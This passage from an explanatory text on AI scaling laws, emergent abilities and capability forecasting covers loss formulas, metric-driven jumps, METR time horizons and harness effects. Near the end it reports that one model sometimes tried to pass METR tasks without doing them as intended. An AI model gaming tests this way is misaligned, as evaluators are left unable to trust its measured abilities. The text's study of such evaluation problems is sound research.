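Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as predictions become more confident. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term comes from many layers making similar small corrections, whose errors average out.

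A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as m³, so the size exponent is also 1/3. When the model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is 1/3 too. Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. obtained exponents between 0.28 and 0.37, which are reasonably close to 1/3.

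Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents are much lower, at 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories may describe different stages of training, with the text determining the exponent early and softmax determining it later. Forecasts depend heavily on which theory applies. A thousandfold increase in data would cut the excess loss due to limited data to 38% of its original value with an exponent of 0.141, but to 10% with an exponent of 1/3. Training large models on texts with different values of γ and β should help decide between the theories. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right about such models, the exponent will change with the text, while Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change.

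Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis that needs more testing. In their main fits they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and estimated only the coefficients, which is a weak test of the exponents. They report that fits with free exponents also work well, giving exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for training time. The evidence on width and depth is weaker in the Pythia family of models, which covers a limited range of sizes. Their hypothesis gets some support from other researchers, cited by Cagnetta and colleagues, who have seen power-law scaling on artificial data with no obvious power laws in it.

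Even if the exponents are universal, developers still have to measure the coefficients accurately. In Liu and Gore's theory, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the data and size coefficients. A developer who overestimates that ratio by 10% will therefore overestimate the best number of tokens per parameter by 33%.

### What loss leaves out

All these laws and theories concern the average loss over a large body of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that models had a higher loss on text from other sources, such as books or Wikipedia, than on text like their training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. Lower loss also tends to bring better scores on practical tasks, although predicting those scores from the loss is less reliable than predicting the loss itself, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

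The average can also hide changes in the wrong direction. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It was no less toxic than Gopher either. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 samples of Chinchilla's text with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they considered negligible. They concluded that toxicity in such text is largely independent of loss.

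Rare failures are even harder to see. Suppose a model's loss on one token in every 100,000 is 10 higher than it should be. The model then gives the correct token about 1/22,000 of the probability it should, but the average loss rises by only 0.0001. That is hundreds of times smaller than the difference between the two fitted formulas' predictions for Chinchilla.

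## Abilities that appear abruptly with scale

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task can stay at chance level across a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. They disagree about whether the models change abruptly or only seem to because of the scoring method, and about whether anyone could have predicted the changes.

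### The original cases

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

One example is arithmetic with short numbers, such as adding two three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

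Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

A model's parameter count only roughly predicts when these jumps occur. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better. Wei and colleagues therefore don't claim that an ability requires a particular model size.

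### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

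| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of whole answers right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A model that gets 80% of tokens right has made most of the progress measured by the number of wrong tokens, but it still fails on nearly nine answers in ten. Most of the rise in the share of correct answers comes with the last improvements in token accuracy.

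If a model's loss per token on the correct answer is ℓ, the model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). Its score, the probability of getting all ten tokens right, is then e^(−10ℓ). Halving the loss therefore replaces the score with its square root, so successive halvings raise a score of 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18 and 0.42. Under a simple power law, each halving requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor. As the model grows, a regular decline in loss therefore produces a score that stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

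Small tests make abilities seem to appear more abruptly than they do. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will get nothing right on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten, and will seem to lack the ability altogether. Multiple-choice tests can also produce jumps, because an answer counts as right only when the model gives the correct option more probability than any other. If the strongest wrong option has 35%, raising the correct one from 20% to 34% leaves the score unchanged, but raising it another two points makes the answer count as right.

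*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that a test mixing easy and hard questions can hide gradual progress on each kind. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions is changed.

### Rescoring the same models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, and scores improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than expected by chance.

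The researchers next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there. That share would be weak evidence if most tasks used those metrics anyway, so the researchers also ran a more direct test. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and rescored the model with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared under this metric, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest).

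"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps created on purpose. Small networks were trained to compress and rebuild images, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they were scored only on how many images they rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off.

The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but their results still resembled the calculation's predictions. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts of the analysis, and explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI went further, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in large models. Quanta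 Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### A sharp jump can be foreseeable

The dispute often merges the claim that an ability appears suddenly with the claim that nobody could have predicted when it would appear. A sudden change can still be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. The metric argument is mainly about suddenness, but it also suggests that forecasting is possible. Someone who had measured per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8 in small models could extend that trend and calculate when whole answers would start to come out right.

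But a smooth underlying quantity helps a forecaster only if someone has measured it beforehand and knows how to convert it into the score that matters. Wei and colleagues had already looked for such a quantity. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

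Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and showed that the new scores improved smoothly with scale. They did not test whether someone with only the smaller models could have used that trend to predict how the larger ones would perform. The all-or-nothing score may also be the right one for the purpose, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run.

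### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size. This helps explain why a small model with plenty of good data can beat a much larger one.

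On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Changing the metric did not remove this threshold on the exam questions. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that gives a random option a probability of 100% averages 1.5, so it can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Some of the smooth curves that replaced jumps in the earlier work may reflect this kind of improvement, although Du and colleagues studied different tasks.

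Their results suggest that once researchers know the threshold for a task, they can use a scaling law for the loss to estimate which future model will cross it. But it is hard to find the threshold without training a model that crosses it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, whose scores on the four difficult sets were all close to chance and so gave no sign of a threshold at 2.2. That number also applies only to models with the same training text and the same way of dividing it into tokens, because changing either alters the loss.

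### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores can also be unpredictable when they don't jump. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked the amount of computation used in training.

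Researchers started with the probability that a model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. The next step is normally to ignore everything except the listed options and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. This reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong answers reduced it further.

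The score becomes harder to predict because it also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and three wrong ones 1% each. When these are rescaled to add up to 100%, the correct option has 40%, the largest share, and the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 4%, one wrong option 5% and the other two 1% each. The correct option's probability has doubled, but its rescaled share has dropped to 36% and the model answers wrongly. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

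This weakens the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics probably make better forecasts. The Brier score is continuous, but using it did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think scaling laws for those probabilities may be achievable.

### Differences between random seeds

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

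As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model per size can still see a jump. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and a successful model scores 80 while a failed one scores 0. The average score rises steadily, from 8 to 24, 48 and 72, but the most likely result of training one model of each size is scores of 0, 0, 80 and 80.

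The choice of metric cannot fully explain this. Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its largest loss on any token in the answer, a continuous measure, and the two clusters remained. Their results also count against the idea that a jump marks the smallest size at which a model can learn the task. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

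Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the researchers approximated it by replacing the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continuing training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the scores of 80 copies of the model with half a billion parameters fell into two clusters. Copies in one cluster scored near zero because they could not follow the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times as large scored about 25% or more. The copies of each model shared most of their original training, so the experiment doesn't show how much separately trained large models would differ.

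*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in when an ability appears during training. The study examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

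In the runs that they examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart. At the same point, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly over the text and began to look at specific earlier tokens, such as the one to copy. The researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one, and the earlier model recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, at least for simple tasks in small models. But they needed a model that already had the ability to find the right patterns, so the explanation does not yet provide a forecast. (Nanda and colleagues' measures of progress towards grokking had the same limitation.)

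### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models answer truthfully. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so a better predictor may reproduce their misconceptions more faithfully.

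The decline does not always continue. On a multiple-choice version of the test, smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model did much better. The effect of a training method can also reverse with scale. In one experiment, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones.

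Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found both declines and reversals among the 46 tasks they re-examined. They point out that a trend fitted to small models cannot predict a reversal that happens only in larger ones. A reversal is also not necessarily a fixed property of the task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's models but improved regularly in another's. The groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

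Variation across random seeds can also make the average score fall temporarily as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found this over some ranges of model size in a counting task. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

### Detecting an ability early by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning small models on examples of a task can reveal progress that a flat score hides. A model that fails when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning, and with more examples the ability tends to appear at a smaller scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to forecast when an ability will appear. It models the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold, which depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and then as rising linearly as the loss falls further.

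In an invented example, the ability appears at a loss of 2.6 in models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 2.5 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 100. If the pattern continues, the ability should appear at about 2.3 with ten examples, which are few enough to fit in a prompt. The researchers fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to many such runs. They then extend it to very small amounts of data to forecast the loss at which a model will manage the task from a prompt alone.

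This method addresses the weakness of the loss thresholds because it can locate a threshold before any model crosses it unaided. But researchers must still choose the ability in advance and collect examples of it, and some available models must be good enough to show the ability after fine-tuning. For a dangerous ability, developers would have to deliberately train models on dangerous material.

### What a score of zero shows about a dangerous ability

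Emergence matters more because it may affect safety as well as performance on arithmetic and exam questions. Wei and colleagues note that risks such as deception, or help with producing harmful content, might also appear only in future models. Developers would like to infer from tests of a small model that the next one will be safe, but even a score of zero may not show this.

A model's failure on a dangerous task is weak evidence that the next model will also fail. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model fails in all 100 test attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of completing the attack is below about 3%. But a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes all ten only 2.8% of the time, so 100 failures cannot distinguish it from a model that can't do any of the steps. If the next model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will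 complete the attack in about 60% of attempts.

The metric argument helps safety testers here, because scoring each step separately would reveal the difference between the two models. But this works only if the testers know the steps and the model improves on them gradually. On the two sets of exam questions in Du and colleagues' study, even the probability of the correct answer gave no early sign of later improvement. Results also differ between seeds, so one model's failure does not show that another model of the same size would fail.

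The result also depends on how testers prompt the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing prompts with and without worked examples, and treating the prompting method as part of what a test measures. But some methods work only on large models. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Testers who tried it on a small model would have seen no benefit, and could have wrongly concluded that it would not help a larger one.

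## Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

Developers, governments and safety testers have to prepare for AI models that do not exist yet. A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss, but these groups mostly want to know what the model will be able to do. Some forecasters try to predict its score on a single task, while others combine many tasks into one measure of progress and extend the trend. The combined measures have been steadier, but they do not show which ability will arrive next.

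### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of a single ability is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of the model's programs that work when run. OpenAI recorded its forecast before GPT-4 had finished training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

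OpenAI assumed a power law for the logarithm of the pass rate:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here C is the computation used in training, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose a small model passes a problem 10% of the time, so −ln(pass rate) is 2.30, and each tenfold increase in computation multiplies that number by 0.6. The pass rate then rises to 25%, 44% and 61% after one, two and three such increases.

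OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This method doesn't suit the hardest problems. If the small models never solve a problem, their measured pass rate is zero, the logarithm of zero is undefined, and there is no curve to extend. Yet a forecast is most valuable for these problems, because solving them would show that a new model can do something no earlier one could.

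OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation may also be unusually long for this kind of forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a backtest in which researchers used models trained with less computation to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most, then compared the prediction with the known result. The forecasts were useful when some of the models used to make them were within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation. Without those models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The backtest covered one set of models on one benchmark, so the factor of 100 may not apply elsewhere.

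### How often a task follows a trend

Forecasters often predict a model's loss with a scaling law, then convert it into a task score with a second fitted curve. Lourie and colleagues checked how often a simple conversion works, using another team's published results for 46 tasks. It fitted well for only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved.

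The conversion also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. To compare models trained on different text, they measure each model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a set of conversational questions called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, so changing the validation text was enough to reverse which models seemed better.

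Some irregular results may come from poor data. In another team's experiments, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. A wider range of models made the trend easier to see. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may eventually make these forecasts reliable, just as training neural networks became routine after years of difficulty. For now, they advise checking that a trend exists for the specific task and setup before extending it.

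### Newer forecasting methods

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, who wrote that study, also worked on a method that doesn't assume any particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the training histories of language models. It takes a model's task scores from the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

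Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve had the advantage of using the true later losses. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that learns from past scores, and the rest came from the detailed token probabilities. The network also gave a range for each prediction that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and it did 77.6% of the time.

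Developers often need to know which of two training runs will end up better. The network predicted this correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve and 50% for chance. Because it needs data from the first fifth of a run, it can help a developer decide whether to continue training but not whether to start. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a fixed set of answers and on models with at most 12 billion parameters.

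In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for progress in models that still fail a task. They show the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's next token is among the five the model ranks as most likely. A model that cannot produce the solution itself may still rank the right next step highly, and this ranking can improve long before the model's score on the task does.

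They tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using copies saved during the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from computation. Results on individual tasks varied much more:

| Error in percentage points | Expert solutions | Loss | Computation |
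|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tasks. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, but on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from computation was almost exact. A forecaster who cares about one task can't tell in advance which method to trust. The evidence also comes from a single model, and none of the tasks required it to use tools or act over many steps.

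Another approach is to estimate the best score anyone is likely to achieve with a given amount of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models, many with the same pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) but different later training. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below, then checked whether the curve still held for models released over the next few months.

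On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. But a shortfall of two points means that twice as many models beat the curve as expected, 4% instead of 2%. The researchers also tested each curve only within the range of computation it already covered. It therefore predicts how well developers will use familiar amounts of computation, but not what they will achieve with much more.

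On difficult mathematics problems, new models kept scoring above the curve. The researchers estimate that the best score to expect from a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026. Size alone would therefore have been a very poor guide to progress in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the expected best score rose less, from 15% to 52%.

### Why an average is steadier

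Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave about 15 points a year, using data up to December 2025.

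This trend would have made a good forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 14 or 15 points a year gives 165 or 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, scored 167.

The trend has changed before. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than it had until then. A forecast based on the old rate would have been about 14 points too low after two years, or roughly a year of progress at the new rate.

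An average score can rise steadily even if the score on each test jumps. Suppose there are ten tests, and every three months a different one jumps from 0 to 100. The average rises by 10 points every three months, but it doesn't show which test will jump next.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores, and that only one of them clearly increased with pretraining computation. This supports using a single index for general progress, but abilities that depend on other factors may not follow it.

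### Three trends from the same time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress in human working time. Its tasks, mostly in software and research, take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length refers to the amount of human labour involved, however long the model takes, according to a 2026 note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors. The time horizon is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own.

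METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with the task's length t according to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls. For example, a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks and at 80% of tasks that take 1.2 hours. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore look at a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

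METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes, and each implies a different horizon for November 2026. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, for instance, the horizon would double 1.86 times in 365 days and reach about 19 hours (320 minutes × 2^1.86).

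| Start of trend | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times | 19 hours | June 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9 times | 37 hours | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 17 times | 93 hours | August 2026 |

A trend fitted to a longer period uses more data, but it will underestimate growth if progress has accelerated. Using only recent data would capture the acceleration, but forecasters could mistake a brief burst for a lasting change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

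The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The forecast for November 2026 therefore ranges from 10 hours, using the low end and the slowest trend, to 211 hours, using the high end and the fastest trend.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones, including a 55% increase for GPT-5. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 longest tasks, so METR estimated how long the others would take them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people.

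### A correction and a disputed score

In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had made the success curves too shallow. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If the starting figure is 20% lower, the three forecasts for November 2026 become about 15, 30 and 74 hours. The doubling times should also get slightly longer, because the newest models' horizons fell the most.

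The same analysis shows that a horizon estimate can depend strongly on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon itself. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, METR's estimate would have dropped to 9 hours, because removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper.

Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered the estimate of the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The slowest of the three trends implies about 7 hours for February 2026, and the fastest about 9.5. Progress therefore appears faster than all three trends when measured on the full set of tasks, but close to the slowest trend when measured on the private tasks alone. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can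 affect the estimate.

Cheating made the next case worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
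| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For late June 2026, the three trends imply horizons of about 11, 17 and 28 hours. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol matches the slowest trend, and the other two estimates are far above the fastest. How cheating is treated therefore matters more than which trend is used. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

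METR's task collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. All three uncorrected forecasts for November 2026 are above 16 hours. Unless METR adds enough longer tasks, nobody will be able to tell which forecast was right.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of a harness

Scores on a single benchmark can change much faster than an average across benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

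With only the March result, a forecaster had no trend to extend. A straight line from March through July would have given about 40% for early September, more than 20 points too low. The Capabilities Index stayed close to its usual trend over the same period.

On the day it recorded 62.7%, the foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a different harness and recorded 99.9%. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. This last job matters in a long game because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the harness discards the move that revealed a rule, the model may have to discover the rule again.

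*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works with any company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. The 99.9% figure is more informative for someone who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra can do with good software. Nobody retrained the model between the two tests, so the 37-point difference came from the software.

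Harnesses do not always make such a large difference. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two harnesses. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the first and 6.0 with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were within the horizons' margins of error, but a comparison of individual tasks showed that GPT-4o and o3 had a real advantage with the first harness.

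What a model can do depends partly on the software that people build around it, so forecasting its abilities also means forecasting that software. A model that scores low in an early test may score higher later because the software can improve after the model's release. Scaling laws that depend only on the model's size, data and computation cannot predict this improvement.

### How expert forecasts have fared

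Experts can account for things a fitted curve leaves out, such as new training methods and better harnesses, but so far this has not made them accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

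A researcher at METR had a similar experience. She made her forecasts in January 2026, when the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

These errors do not show that every expert forecast is too cautious. In a survey from April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this would happen before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Models can master a benchmark years before they can do a whole job, so an expert whose benchmark forecasts were wrong could still be right about jobs.

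### Good enough for planning

Forecasts can be useful for planning even when their numbers differ widely. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two changes the forecast date of any milestone by only 131 days. The three trends give horizons for November 2026 that differ almost fivefold, but their dates for reaching a 40-hour horizon are within about ten months of one another. Under all three, a government that wants rules in place before models can do a week's work would need to start immediately.

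Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend using their curves to set budgets and notice when progress speeds up. The METR researcher who warned about misreadings of the time horizon still believes in the paper's core results. The researcher's main complaint is that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

Forecasting a specific dangerous ability is harder than forecasting overall performance. A developer that needs to know whether its next model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without help can't tell from a forecast that the Capabilities Index will rise by 15 points, because the success rate on a single task can rise from almost zero to well over half while the index stays on its trend. The developer can extrapolate from results on the task itself only if earlier models sometimes succeeded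 at it. It also has to allow for harnesses that nobody has built yet.

Trends can therefore reasonably guide decisions about when to prepare, but they are poor evidence that a model will be safe. The measures based on expert solutions are the most promising way to narrow this gap, because they can detect progress in a model that still fails every attempt. But an attack on a network can succeed in many ways, and a model could find one that is missing from the expert's solution. Patel and colleagues have not tested their method on such tasks, so developers still need to test each new model directly, with the best harness they can build.

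## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

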